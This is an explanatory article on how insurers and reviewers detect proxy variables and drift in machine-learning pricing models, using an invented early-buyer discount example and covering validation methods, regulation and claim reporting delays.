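# How underwriters and actuaries find hidden proxies in AI insurance pricing

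## How insurance prices are set and how a proxy variable fails

Insurers set a premium by estimating, before a policy begins, what its claims will cost, then adding expenses and profit. An insurer doesn't know what one driver will cost next year, but it knows fairly well what ten thousand similar drivers cost in the past. So insurers sort customers by traits they can observe, such as the driver's age or the type of car, and use statistical models, many now built with machine learning, to link those traits to past claims. A machine learning model finds inputs that correlate with claims, but fitting it doesn't distinguish inputs that cause claims from inputs that only correlate with the cause, and the difference starts to matter when customers change their habits.

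### From past claims to a price

Actuaries begin with exposure, the amount of cover in force over time. One car insured for a year counts as one car-year, as do two cars insured for six months each. Claim frequency is the number of claims divided by exposure, and claim severity is the average cost of a claim. Frequency multiplied by severity gives the pure premium, the expected claim cost per unit of exposure. The textbook *Basic Ratemaking* (2016) defines it equivalently as total losses divided by total exposures. If 100,000 car-years produce 8,000 claims that cost £24 million in total, the frequency is 8%, the severity is £3,000 and the pure premium is £240.

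The customer pays more than that. An insurer aiming for a loss ratio (claim costs divided by premiums for the same period) of 70% would charge about £343. All these figures are less certain than they look. An actuary can count paid claims or reported ones, and can include or exclude those that closed at no cost. Some of last month's accidents also have not been reported to the insurer yet.

To get from averages to a price for one customer, insurers commonly use a generalised linear model, or GLM. Its inputs are rating factors, facts about the customer or the insured object that move the price. Goldburd, Khare and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized Linear Models for Insurance Rating*, describe the usual form, in which the logarithm of the expected value μ (a claim frequency, say) is a weighted sum of the inputs x:

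ln μ = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₚxₚ

Software finds the weights β that best fit past claims. Undoing the logarithm turns the sum into a product, so each rating factor multiplies the price by its own number, which actuaries call a relativity. A relativity of 0.75 lowers the price by a quarter.

Multiplying rating factors is attractive because people can read the result. Chalk, Deacon and colleagues (2025) give the example of the Cessna 172M, a four-seat light aircraft, in *From GLMs to Comprehensive Insurance Pricing*. Its factors are 1.30 for make, 1.15 for model, 1.69 for weight class and 0.41 for having one engine. Multiplied together with a few other factors, these give 1.37. Various helicopters come out above 3. Somebody who knows aircraft can compare these numbers and judge whether the gap is believable.

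A boosted-tree model gives up most of that legibility for accuracy. It starts from a rough prediction and fits a small decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the inputs, to the errors that remain. Each later tree is fitted to the errors left by the trees before it. Chalk and colleagues used a boosted model with 1,000 trees as a benchmark on aircraft incidents, and their GLM performed about 10% worse. But the trees can combine inputs almost without limit. An input might matter only for certain ages in certain areas, in which case no single line in a table shows its effect.

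Pricing actuaries build these models and turn the output into rates. Underwriters evaluate applications and decide whether to approve them, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Insurance Underwriters*. Software now does most of that work in car insurance, but a person still evaluates an application to insure a fleet of aircraft. Model validators check that a model performs as its builders intended and suits the business's use of it. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *Model Governance* (2021) bases its description of their job on banking guidance on "effective challenge", meaning criticism that can find a model's limits and get it changed. These jobs overlap, but the people in them learn different things. For example, an underwriter may hear that customers have learned to answer a question in a certain way long before an actuary could see it in the claims.

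### Two kinds of stand-in

Goldburd and colleagues split every outcome into a systematic part, which the model's inputs account for, and a random part, which is everything else. The random part includes both pure chance and the effects of real causes that nobody recorded. If a model leaves out driver age, the effect of age becomes part of the random part.

If a model leaves out a cause of claims but includes an input that correlates with it, fitting the model attributes part of the cause's effect to that input. Chalk and colleagues describe how, when a credit score is dropped from a GLM, any features that correlate strongly with it pick up some of its effect. Such an input is called a proxy variable because it predicts claims by correlating with a cause of them, without being that cause. Proxies are common in insurance, and many are harmless. Age, for example, doesn't itself cause accidents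 but stands in for inexperience, among other things. It is a reliable proxy because nobody can change their age to get a better quote.

One way to tell a causal feature from a proxy is to ask whether changing it would change the person's true outcome, which is how *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) distinguishes them. A driver who halves their mileage to get a lower premium becomes less likely to crash, but one who buys the policy on a different day does not.

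The word "proxy" has a second meaning in insurance that is often confused with the first. In debates about fairness, it means an input that stands in for a protected trait, a characteristic such as race on which the law forbids or limits differences in price. *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (2022) points out that even when the trait is deleted from the data, a model can infer it from inputs that correlate with it, and that complex models often do so during fitting without anyone intending it. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) treats this "proxy discrimination" as a special case of omitted-variable bias, the distortion that leaving out one variable causes in the estimates for the others. Here the omitted variable is the protected trait.

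When a proxy for a cause of claims stops working, prices become wrong, and comparing them with claims will eventually show the error. That comparison can miss a proxy for a characteristic that the law bars from pricing. Suppose men claim twice as often as women, the law bars gender from pricing, and more men than women drive powerful cars. A model without gender will charge extra for powerful cars, partly because of the engine and partly because more of their drivers are men. Claims on those cars may match the predictions year after year, so the comparison finds nothing wrong, while a woman with a powerful car keeps paying for a difference that the law ruled out. The same input can have both problems.

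Insurers do not always know what their inputs stand for. *Why the same insurance risk can now produce very different prices* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports on an Australian review of online motor insurance applications across 13 insurers and 58 brands. Some insurers could not show how certain questions were relevant to their decisions.

### When the link changes

Insurers fit a pricing model to data from one period and use it to set prices in a later one. Virtual drift is a change between those periods in the mix of policies (the distribution of the inputs X), while the link between inputs and claims (the distribution of claims Y given X) stays the same. Concept drift is a change in that link, whether or not the distribution of X also changes. *Model Monitoring* (Brauer, Menzel and Wüthrich, 2025) applies these machine-learning terms to non-life insurance.

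Suppose an insurer advertises to students and its customers become younger on average. If 20-year-olds still claim at the same rate as before, this is virtual drift, and the price for 20-year-olds is still right. If phones make young drivers more distracted and 20-year-olds claim at a higher rate, this is concept drift. *What Changed?* (2026) recommends retraining the model for concept drift. For virtual drift, it recommends reweighting the data or collecting more of it, because retraining can make the predictions worse.

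Virtual drift can still be harmful. Brauer and colleagues note that a model can do worse just because the book has grown in an area where the model was already weak. Chalk and colleagues give the example of an insurer that starts accepting coastal homes after previously refusing them.

Concept drift often has a hidden cause. Widmer and Kubat, in *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts*, mention a system that learned to shift work between overloaded computers using only the lengths of the queues. What a long queue meant depended on the type of work in it, which the system had no data on, so the right rule changed whenever the type of work did.

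### The early buyers

British car insurance has a rating factor with this weakness. Insurers charge less to people who buy their policy a few weeks before it starts. *When is the best time to renew my car insurance?* (Newell, 2026) gives median prices for policies sold through the comparison site MoneySuperMarket between August and October 2026. Drivers who bought on the day cover began paid £692, those who bought ten days ahead paid £451, and those who bought 26 days ahead paid £393. Insurers told the consumer site MoneySavingExpert, for its guide *When is the best time to renew car insurance?*, that they charge less because buying ahead suggests a careful, organised person. Some said they had seen a direct link between last-minute buying and more claims.

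Those medians exaggerate the effect of the date itself, since late buyers may differ from early ones in other ways that insurers also price. A complaint to the UK's Financial Ombudsman Service, *DRN-4618810*, gives a cleaner comparison. A driver got a quote about 30 days ahead, then asked at the last minute for cover to start one day sooner, and the premium rose by about 15%. The ombudsman checked the insurer's pricing rules and confirmed that closeness to the start date was one of its rating factors. This is one case at one insurer, but the rise is much smaller than the 76% difference between £393 and £692.

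Both consumer sites now tell everyone to buy about three weeks early, but few people seem to follow the advice so far. Which?'s *10 million motorists let car insurance auto renew* reports that 2% of drivers buy on the cheapest day, 26 days ahead, and most still buy in the last few days. So the link between early buying and careful driving may well still hold. In the following invented example, it no longer does.

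A motor insurer's book has 8,000 car-years from careful drivers, whose claim frequency is 6%, and 92,000 from ordinary drivers, whose claim frequency is 8%. In the training data, all the careful drivers bought three weeks early and nobody else did. The insurer records the purchase date but not carefulness, so its model prices early buyers at 6% and everyone else at 8%. The resulting relativity of 0.75 is exactly right until comparison sites advise everyone to buy early and 12,000 ordinary drivers do so.

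| | Car-years | Claims the model predicts | Claims that occur | Actual frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early buyers, before the advice | 8,000 | 480 | 480 | 6.0% |
| All others, before | 92,000 | 7,360 | 7,360 | 8.0% |
| Early buyers, after the advice | 20,000 | 1,200 | 1,440 | 7.2% |
| All others, after | 80,000 | 6,400 | 6,400 | 8.0% |

Ignoring random variation, careful drivers among the early buyers now make 480 claims a year and ordinary drivers make 960. That is a claim frequency of 7.2%, but the price assumes 6%. At £3,000 a claim, the 240 claims that the model did not predict cost £720,000 a year. If the insurer had aimed for a loss ratio of 70%, the ratio for early buyers would now be 84%. The ratio for the whole book would be just over 72%, an increase small enough that people would tend to attribute it to a bad winter.

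The make-up of the early-buyer group has changed, but careful drivers still claim at 6% and ordinary drivers at 8%, and the book still produces 7,840 claims in total. If c is the share of careful drivers in the group, the group's claim frequency is c × 6% + (1 − c) × 8%. As c fell from 100% to 40%, that frequency rose from 6% to 7.2%. The model's only input is the purchase date, and this is concept drift because the relationship between that input and claims has changed.

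If carefulness had been an input, the same events would have caused only virtual drift. The purchase dates would have shifted, but the claim frequencies for careful and ordinary drivers would not have changed, and every price would still have been right. So whether a change counts as virtual or concept drift depends partly on which inputs the model has.

In the example the mix of policies moved as well, since early buyers went from 8% of the book to 20%. Anyone who watched only the mix would have taken this for good news: more business in the low-risk group, and a predicted frequency for the whole book that fell from 7.84% to 7.6%. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, show why the two movements tend to come together. When an unobserved variable influences both the inputs and the outcome, a shift in that variable can change the mix of inputs and the link to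 the outcome at once. What stays stable is the relationship given the hidden variable, which is no help to someone who cannot observe it. (In their set-up the hidden variable itself becomes more or less common. Here careful drivers remain 8% of the book and merely stop being the only ones who buy early. The model suffers in the same way.)

Early buying was a good rating factor as long as only careful drivers did it. Insurers don't necessarily have to discard every proxy, however, because Reddy and colleagues found that extra inputs carrying information about the hidden cause can make predictions hold up better under such shifts. They also cite a benchmark of 16 datasets in which models with all available inputs beat models with only the causal ones, even on data from new settings.

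If every ordinary driver bought early, the group's claim frequency would rise to 7.84%, the average for the book, and nothing would justify the discount. The frequency could rise above that average if the people who chase the discount are worse drivers than average. Chalk and colleagues warn that a discount can turn into a surcharge once customers game it, meaning that the claims of those who qualify would then justify charging them more than everyone else.

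The wrong price can also last for years after the change. Brauer and colleagues describe a typical annual cycle in which an insurer develops a model in 2024, fits it to claims from 2020 to 2023, and uses it to set prices for 2025. If the advice to buy early spread during 2024, the insurer would set prices for all of 2025 with a model fitted to no claims from the new early buyers. Refitting on newer data corrects the price only partly, because a GLM averages over the years in its data. With one year from before the advice and one from after, the insurer would have 1,920 claims on 28,000 car-years of early buyers and would price them at a claim rate of 6.9%, still below 7.2%.

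## Reviewing a model's variables before it is used

An insurer can start looking for proxies before a model prices any policies. The reviewer is usually a model validator, working with the actuary who built the model and an underwriter who knows the customers. The reviewer goes through the inputs one at a time and asks whether each would keep predicting claims if customers behaved differently. It makes sense to begin with written reasons for each input, which take little effort, and then move on to refits, comparisons and plots. The early-buyer discount is a hard case because it was exactly right on all the data the insurer had when it built the model.

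### The reason, and what would end it

For every variable, an expert writes down why it should affect claims and what event would break the link. Annual mileage is easy to explain because people who drive more have more chances to crash. That link would weaken if customers started lying about their mileage. Insurers already explain the link between purchase date and claims by saying that organised people buy early and drive carefully. That link would break if customers found out that buying early is cheaper.

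Writing that last sentence requires no claims data, and no other check in the review would have flagged the variable while every early buyer was still a careful driver. A sensible reviewer would probably have kept the flagged variable and added the breaking event to a watch list, because the discount was accurate and dropping it would have overcharged careful customers. The exercise depends on the expert's judgement, which can be unreliable, and people can think up a plausible reason for almost any correlation.

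Even so, some of the insurers in the Australian review of motor applications would have got stuck here.

US actuaries may soon have to do part of this exercise. A proposed revision of ASOP 12, the Actuarial Standards Board's standard on *Risk Classification (for All Practice Areas)*, would require a "rational explanation" that the link between a variable and claims is "not obscure, irrelevant, or arbitrary". It would not require anyone to name the event that would break the link. The closest requirement in the draft is to take account of known or emerging outside influences that could seriously harm the way an insurer groups its customers. Advice on a comparison site would seem to be one such influence.

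### Refitting without the variable

Next the modeller removes the variable, refits the model on the same data and checks how the other effects change. In an ordinary linear model, the weight on another input z changes by exactly β × δ, where β is the removed variable's weight and δ is how much that variable changes with each unit of z when the remaining inputs are held fixed. A GLM with a log link behaves in roughly the same way. So another input's effect changes noticeably only if the removed variable mattered and overlaps with that input.

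Suppose the motor insurer also records whether customers pay yearly or monthly. Three quarters of careful drivers pay yearly but only half of ordinary drivers do, and paying yearly has no effect of its own on claims. With the purchase date in the model, the relativity for paying yearly is 1.00. Without it, the relativity falls to 0.98, because yearly payers have a claim frequency of 7.77% and monthly payers 7.92%.

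That small shift suggests that the purchase date and the payment method both carry information about something else, which an underwriter might guess is related to the customer's character. The evidence is weak, though, because real causes also overlap with other inputs, as mileage does with distance to work. If no other effect shifts, the variable could be a cause in its own right or the only stand-in for something nobody recorded. On removing early buying, the reviewer would have seen a tiny shift in one other effect and a clear loss of accuracy, which most reviewers would have taken as a reason to keep the variable.

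The refit does show how much money depends on each variable, which helps a reviewer decide where to spend time. It can also justify removing inputs that add little. Jim Weiss, an actuary at the insurance data firm ISO, warned that "the more parameters you have, the more quickly the models can deteriorate", according to United Policyholders' *Regulators and the Predictive Modeling Challenge*. In a live poll at the same session, simplicity often came out as the most important quality in a model, ahead of accuracy and stability.

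### Comparing years, regions and sales channels

If a variable is a cause of claims, its effect should be fairly similar from one year or region to the next. A stand-in can have a strong effect in one place and none in another, because the thing it stands for may not go along with it everywhere. To check, the modeller gives the variable a separate effect in each group k:

ln μ = … + βx + γₖx

Here γₖ is the extra effect in that group, and values far from zero need explaining.

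The early-buyer relativity would have been 0.75 in every year before the advice spread, so a reviewer comparing years would have found no problem with the variable. Comparing sales channels is more likely to reveal the problem, since people who use comparison sites would probably learn the trick first. Suppose 4,000 careful drivers bought early through comparison sites and another 4,000 bought early directly, and that 2,000 ordinary drivers on the comparison sites had already learned to buy early. The early buyers on those sites would make 400 claims on 6,000 car-years, a relativity of 0.83 against 0.75 for direct sales. That gap would be a correct and timely warning, but chance alone would produce one that large about one time in five, so a reviewer could easily dismiss it.

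US regulators make a similar comparison for regions. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state insurance regulators coordinate their work, published a white paper on reviewing predictive models in rate filings, the documents in which insurers justify their prices to a state. NAIC (2025) reprints it in a draft manual for its own model reviewers. Many insurers fit one model to nationwide data, so the NAIC advises regulators to ask which states the data came from and why it is relevant to their own state. Hurricane data, for example, should be used only for places where hurricanes can occur. The NAIC also points out that a GLM's estimates treat the data as fully credible even when a segment has very little of it, so reviewers must also check the margins of error.

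### Testing on a later period

Modellers routinely hold back a test sample to see how a model performs on policies it was not fitted to. Picking those policies at random is easy, but it hides the kind of change that stops a proxy from working.

Early buyers had a combined claim frequency of about 6.9% over the year before the advice and the year after. If the insurer sets aside a random fifth of the data from both years for testing and fits the model to the rest, both samples have about that frequency. The model predicts 384 claims from early buyers in the test sample and 384 occur, an actual-to-expected ratio (A/E) of 1.00. If the insurer instead fits the model to the earlier year and tests it on the later one, the model predicts 1,200 claims from early buyers and 1,440 occur, an A/E of 1.20. The A/E for everyone else is 1.00, which rules out a bad winter as the explanation.

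This test leaves the newest data out of the fitting, so modellers usually refit the model on all the years afterwards. A bigger limitation is that the test can only detect a change that is already in the data. An insurer that fitted its model to claims from 2020 to 2022 and tested it on 2023 would have approved the early-buyer variable if the advice only spread in 2024.

The Actuarial Standards Board's *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 56*, which covers modelling in general, leaves the choice of test open. It says an actuary should validate that a model's output reasonably represents what is being modelled. The options it lists include comparing the output with historical results, checking it on held-out data and comparing it with another model's output. But held-out data means any data the modeller deliberately withholds, so a random fifth of the data would qualify.

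The level of detail in the review also matters. Wüthrich (2026), in *A Practical Guide on Graphical Model Validation*, distinguishes between premiums that are at the right level for the whole book and premiums that cover the claims within each price group. In the later-year test above, the A/E for the whole book is only 1.03, but that figure doesn't show whether each price group covers its own claims.

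Wüthrich also points out that the length of time a policy was in force can act as a proxy, even though it is not on the list of rating factors. Imagine 90 policies that run for a full year and cost the insurer £200 each, and ten that end after six months because an accident wrote off the car, costing £2,000 each. The true cost is £38,000 over 95 car-years, or £400 per car-year. Calculating the cost per car-year for each policy and then averaging the policies equally gives £580. Worse, length of cover would be highly predictive in a model that could use it as an input, although the insurer cannot know it when it sells the policy. Wüthrich suggests plotting predictions against claims separately for different lengths of cover to see whether the length is standing in for a missing risk factor.

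### Reading partial-dependence plots and Shapley values

A boosted-tree model has no table of relativities to read, so reviewers use explanation methods to find out how each input affects its output. Two of the most common are partial-dependence plots and Shapley values.

To draw a partial-dependence plot, the software takes every policy in the data, changes one variable to the same value v on all of them, leaves the other inputs alone, and averages the model's predictions. It then repeats this for other values of v and plots the averages. If f is the model and zᵢ are the other inputs of policy i, the height of the curve at v is:

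PD(v) = (1/n) × [f(v, z₁) + f(v, z₂) + … + f(v, zₙ)]

Correlated inputs cause trouble because the method creates policies that cannot exist. If the variable is years since passing the driving test and v is 20, the data now include 19-year-olds who passed 20 years ago. The training data contained no such drivers. A tree model still gives them the price at the end of whichever branch they fall into, and those meaningless prices go into the average.

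Shapley values, which come from game theory, explain one prediction at a time. The idea is to start from the average prediction, reveal the customer's inputs one by one, and record how far the expected prediction moves at each step. Because the order matters, the method averages over all possible orders. With p inputs, the share of input j is:

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

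The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the expected prediction when only the inputs in S are known. The shares add up to the difference between this customer's prediction and the average prediction.

The difficulty is in calculating v(S), because the software has to choose how to fill in the unknown inputs. Suppose the model uses only the purchase date, and that every early buyer pays yearly and nobody else does. The model predicts 6% for an early buyer, 1.84 percentage points below the average of 7.84%.

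- If the software fills in unknown inputs from the whole book, the purchase date gets all −1.84 points and the payment method gets zero. This describes the model correctly, but only after running it on early buyers who pay monthly, and there are none.
- If the software fills them in only from customers who match the known inputs, learning the payment method reveals the purchase date. Each input then gets −0.92 points, and the reviewer concludes that the payment method affects the price when the model ignores it.

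Neither method would have exposed early buying as a stand-in. The Shapley values would have shown a sizeable discount in the expected direction. The partial-dependence plot would have shown 8% for late buyers and 6% for early ones, correctly describing the model. Someone might also mistake the 6% for a forecast of the frequency if everybody bought early, which would actually be 7.84%. Both methods explain the model's prices, and the plot for a stand-in the model has learned will look sensible. They are more useful for catching odd patterns, such as a price that jumps at one age, and for showing which inputs in a complicated model should have a written justification.

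Regulators are still extending their guidance to models other than the plain GLM. The NAIC's *GAM Appendix to White Paper* (2023) covers models that replace straight lines with curves, and its *Appendix B-RGLM* (2024) covers GLMs that shrink weak effects towards zero. But in the draft 2025 manual, the checklist of documents that states should collect from insurers covered only GLMs, and checklists for other models were to follow.

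### Scores bought from vendors

Insurers also buy inputs that are the output of another model. The NAIC calls these sub-models and gives credit scores and household scores as examples. It advises regulators to review them the same way as the main model, and to obtain the vendor's name, the version, the variables inside the score and the data source. Regulators should also check whether a variable enters the price twice, once inside the score and once on its own.

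That last check matters for proxies. If a vendor's "customer reliability" score included how early people buy, an insurer could remove the purchase date from its own inputs and still base prices on it through the score. The insurer could refit its model without the score, but it couldn't remove just the purchase date from the score.

Bought scores can also distort tests that compare time periods. If the vendor changed the score in 2024, a comparison of 2023 with 2025 mixes changes in customers with changes in the score. Bought scores can also distort a later-period test, because a vendor asked to score old policies may use the current version, which it may have fitted to claims from the years the insurer wants to predict. The insurer needs the score as it stood on the day it sold each policy.

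When actuaries can't see inside a vendor's model, the Actuarial Standards Board expects them to disclose how far they rely on it. They should still make a reasonable attempt to understand its original purpose, how it generally works, what it is sensitive to, and its strengths and limitations. That is much less than a reason for each variable, but it may be all the vendor will give. The NAIC also warns that later experience can undermine a sub-model that a state has already accepted, so reviewers can't rely on past approval alone.

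States have pushed vendors and insurers to disclose more about their models. In *Some States Jumping the Gun on Predictive Modeling Review*, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, complained that regulators in Maine had begun demanding previously undisclosed details of models that use credit-based insurance scores. It worried that insurers no longer knew what a filing had to contain. In spring 2026, an NAIC working group advanced a framework for vendors that supply insurers with pricing and underwriting services, according to Mitchell Williams' *NAIC 2026 Spring Meeting Summary* (2026). The framework is meant to set standards for data and model integrity and provide for ongoing monitoring, while protecting the vendors' intellectual property.

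Reviews will probably stay uneven. Under the draft manual, the NAIC's own staff would mostly limit their reviews to the 20 largest insurance groups and to vendors operating in at least ten states. State departments, many of which have no actuary of their own, would be left to review smaller vendors' scores.

### Features extracted by language models, and embeddings

A broker who wants cover for a factory sends the insurer a submission, which may include forms, inspection reports and emails. A language model can read these documents and fill in fields such as "sprinklers: yes", which then become inputs to a pricing or underwriting model. An expert can easily explain why sprinklers belong in the model, but the input can still be misleading if sprinklers don't have the expected relationship with fire claims or if the field doesn't match what the documents say.

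Vague fields are riskier. If the language model fills in "management quality: high", it may be responding to how well the broker writes. As in the early-buyer problem, the signal could change without any change in the risk. If brokers started using language models to draft their submissions, every factory would appear to have excellent managers, even though nothing in the factories had changed.

A reviewer can test the extraction separately from the pricing. People can fill in the same fields for a sample of old submissions, and the reviewer can compare their answers with the language model's. The reviewer can also rewrite a submission in clumsy language, keeping every fact the same, and see whether any field changes. The insurer should repeat both checks whenever it switches to a new version of the language model, and run all the old submissions through that version before comparing years.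 Tests on later periods need extra care because the training data may reveal what happened after a submission was written. For example, a language model trained on text from 2026 may have been trained on reports of a 2024 factory fire, which could affect the fields it extracts from the factory's 2023 submission.

Embeddings are even harder to review. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a neural network produces from a text or an image, such as an aerial photograph of a roof. Similar roofs get similar lists, which makes the numbers useful for predicting claims, but no single number has to mean anything. In a model that takes a weighted sum of the numbers, the modeller could rotate the list and the weights in the same way and get exactly the same prices with different numbers in every position. So a Shapley value for the 37th number is meaningless. Nobody can define that number either,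 although the NAIC tells regulators to require definitions of all data elements that can affect the premium.

The reviewer has to treat the embedding as a single input, but can still refit the model without it, compare its overall contribution across regions, and test it on a later year. To guess what the embedding stands for, the reviewer can train a small model to predict known facts from it. If the embedding of a roof can be used to predict which company took the photograph, the pricing model may be relying on differences between photography companies, and the link would break when the insurer changed supplier. The reviewer can also show an underwriter the roofs with the highest and lowest predicted claims. If the underwriter notices that the roofs with the highest predictions all have overhanging trees, the insurer can record trees as an input and measure how much the embedding still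 adds.

Data vendors have begun to treat explainability as a selling point. Sawford (2026), in *Verisk’s Sawford argues explainable AI is insurance’s future*, argues that the next phase of AI in insurance will depend on whether firms can explain and validate the decisions it assists. Verisk has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells data and models to insurers, but the point still applies to embeddings.

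### Does a rating factor need a causal explanation?

The version of ASOP 12 in force is still the Actuarial Standards Board's *Risk Classification (for All Practice Areas)* (2005). It lets actuaries justify a risk characteristic by showing that claims vary with it, without establishing cause and effect. The proposed revision would not require causal proof either, but it adds the rational explanation. The Casualty Actuarial Society's slides on the revision, *Revision of ASOP 12 Risk Classification* (2023), list correlation versus causality among the issues, along with machine learning and "black box processes". A task force was still working on the text in 2025, according to the board's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), and the board's latest news in September 2026 did not report its adoption.

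A draft of the NAIC's white paper would have had regulators ask modellers to "go beyond correlation" and document a basic causal understanding of each variable. *The State Rating Statutes and Constitutional Policymaking*, by the insurers' trade body NAMIC, argued that the draft added a causation requirement to state rating laws that do not mention causation, and that a white paper cannot change the law. R Street Institute's *R Street Comments on CASTF Predictive Model White Paper* argued that causality is notoriously difficult to prove, so the standard could make modelling untenable, and that the NAIC had not shown that consumers would be better off.

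The NAIC's *Predictive Model White Paper* (2020) states that nothing in it could change the legal standards for approving rates. The version adopted in April 2021 lists causality versus correlation among the topics outside its scope. It still advises determining whether each input is related to expected losses or expenses, which an insurer can do with a correlation.

The regulators were addressing a real problem, because an insurer that tries 1,000 useless variables and keeps those that pass a 5% significance test will keep about 50. Outsiders would also find it hard to check NAMIC's assurance that insurers vet their variables properly. Asking insurers to explain their variables would remove some of the 50, but strictly requiring each variable to be a cause of losses would remove even a reliable proxy such as driver age. Insurers can't run an experiment on age because nobody can assign people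 an age.

Early buying would easily have met a requirement for a rational explanation, which seems like a reasonable compromise. The correlation was real, and the explanation was sensible and probably true. But the review needed a statement of what would break the link, and neither side of the dispute was asking for one.

Another clause in ASOP 12 is more relevant to early buying. The 2005 text says a risk characteristic should rest on verifiable facts "that cannot be easily manipulated". An insurer can verify a purchase date, but a customer can change it by waiting a day, so early buying arguably fails this test. The proposed revision would accept either verifiable facts or a judgement that the potential for manipulation is not significant. Read literally, it would allow early buying because the purchase date is verifiable. The Actuarial Standards Board may not have intended this. Its example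 in both versions contrasts "blindness" with a measured level of eyesight, which suggests that it was thinking more about vague definitions than about customers who learn which answer gets a lower premium.

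## How long claims take to arrive and how many are needed

Early buying would probably have passed the review, so extra claims from early buyers would have been the first solid sign of trouble. How soon an insurer sees that sign depends on how long claims take to reach its data and how many claims it needs to rule out bad luck.

### From the sale to the data

An insurer that has just sold a one-year motor policy has no claims experience from it yet, because exposure builds up day by day as the cover runs. If the insurer sells 20,000 of these policies to early buyers at an even pace over a year, it has only 10,000 car-years of exposure by the end of that year. The other 10,000 build up over the following year.

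Some of the drivers then crash and, after a delay, report it to the insurer. A claims handler opens a file and enters an estimate of the cost, called a case estimate, then revises it as repair bills, medical reports and lawyers' letters come in. The insurer pays, sometimes in instalments over several years, and closes the file. A period's known claims grow through these steps, and actuaries call this growth claims development.

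The last step is extracting the data. An actuary normally works from a snapshot taken on a fixed date, so anything that happens later is missing until the next snapshot. Suppose a driver buys a policy on 1 June 2025 for cover starting on 22 June, and crashes in March 2026. The claims handler first estimates the cost at £3,000, but raises the estimate to £9,000 by September because the other driver has a neck injury. The insurer settles for £8,000 in 2028. If it extracts data every 31 December, the crash is absent from the 2025 snapshot, appears as a £9,000 claim in the 2026 snapshot, and appears at its final cost only in the 2028 snapshot, more than three years after the sale.

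Reinsurers, who insure insurers, wait even longer for claims. Crevecoeur, Antonio and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the gap between pricing and reserving*, describe contracts under which a Belgian motor insurer reports a claim to its reinsurer only once the estimated cost passes an agreed threshold. A claim for a serious injury that looked minor at first may reach the reinsurer years after the crash, because the insurer's handlers must first raise their estimate above the threshold.

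### How quickly insurers pay

US insurers can deduct claims they haven't paid yet, but only at a discounted value, so the US tax authority, the IRS, has to work out when the payments will fall. Every five years it derives a payment pattern for each type of insurance from the industry's annual statements. The IRS's *Rev. Proc. 2023-10* (2023) gives discount factors based on the patterns for accidents from 2022 to 2026, which come from statements for 2020.

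That document contains the factors but not the payments. It is possible to work backwards, though. Let Uₜ be the amount still unpaid at the end of year t, dₜ the discount factor on that date and v the value today of a dollar due in one year, which is 0.9738 here. The IRS assumes that insurers pay in the middle of each year, so:

dₜUₜ = √v × (Uₜ − Uₜ₊₁) + v × dₜ₊₁Uₜ₊₁

which rearranges to

Uₜ₊₁ / Uₜ = (√v − dₜ) / (√v − v × dₜ₊₁)

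For private motor liability, the first two factors are 0.9617 and 0.9586, so 47% of the money unpaid at the end of year 1 is still unpaid at the end of year 2. The factors don't show how much insurers paid in year 1, so the first column below comes from an older pattern, which the IRS's *Rev. Proc. 2015-52* (2015) prints in full. The later columns combine that starting point with the newer factors.

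| Share of final cost paid by the end of | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to the customer's own car | 90% | over 99% | over 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Private motor liability | 43% | 73% | 86% | 93% | 97% |
| Commercial motor liability | 26% | 49% | 67% | 81% | 90% |
| General liability, occurrence | 10% | 25% | 40% | 55% | 66% |
| Medical liability, claims-made | 6% | 24% | 45% | 59% | 75% |
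| Medical liability, occurrence | 1% | 6% | 16% | 27% | 42% |

Year 1 is the calendar year of the accident, so at its end the average claim is only about six months old. The older pattern alone gives nearly the same table, with no figure differing by more than five points. It also covers more years, and shows insurers having paid only 87% of general liability costs after ten years.

The two medical rows differ because the policies define coverage differently. An occurrence policy covers treatment given during the policy year, however late the patient complains. A claims-made policy covers complaints that arrive during the year, so a late complaint is covered by a later policy. The insurer gets evidence sooner under a claims-made policy, but the evidence may concern treatment from several years earlier.

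An insurer that waits for claim payments before judging a rating factor needs about a year for car damage. For a surgeon's occurrence policy, it will have paid less than half the cost after five years, and will probably have replaced the pricing model by then.

### Why reports come before payments

When a proxy stops working, the number of claims a group makes often changes, and an insurer can count claims as soon as it hears of them. In the early-buyer example, the whole error was in claim frequency, so the insurer could detect it without knowing what any crash would cost.

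In one European motor liability portfolio with 78,627 claims, Crevecoeur and colleagues found that customers reported 96.2% in the calendar year of the accident and another 3.6% in the next year. American private motor insurers have paid only 43% of the cost of claims by the end of the accident year. The gap is far too wide to come only from comparing different countries, or a share of claims with a share of cost.

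Slow settlement also has little effect on the share of claims costs that is still unreported. *A Unified Micro-Model for Loss Reserves, IBNR and Unearned Premium Risk* (2025) tests this by changing the delays in a model of an insurer's claims. Doubling the average reporting delay raised the unreported share by about 17%, and halving it cut that share by more than 25%. Doubling or halving the time to settle made a negligible difference. So an insurer whose customers report claims promptly can still count them early, even if the courts are slow to resolve them.

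Home insurance claims can arrive even faster. Wilsens, Antonio and colleagues (2026), in *Modelling the occurrence and reporting dynamics of weather-related home insurance claims*, studied 267,618 weather claims at a Dutch insurer. Customers reported most of them on the day of the damage or the day after, and the longest delay was about three weeks. The timing of the snapshot still matters slightly, because customers report fewer claims on the same day when the damage happens on a holiday or late in the evening.

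Claim counts don't show changes that affect only the cost of claims. If a rating factor had been a proxy for cars that are cheap to repair, and that link broke, the insurer would see the usual number of claims and would have to wait for the repair bills to notice the change. Early cost figures are also unrepresentative. *Reinforcement Learning for Micro-Level Claims Reserving* (2026) corrects for the fact that claims with longer reporting delays are often larger on average, so the first claims to arrive make a group look cheaper than it is.

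Case estimates fill part of the gap, but they depend on the handlers as well as the claims. The European motor insurer asked its handlers for cautious estimates, so its known costs fell as claims aged. If an insurer told its handlers to be more cautious from next month, every recent claim would look more expensive even though the accidents were no more serious than before.

### Allowing for the claims that are missing

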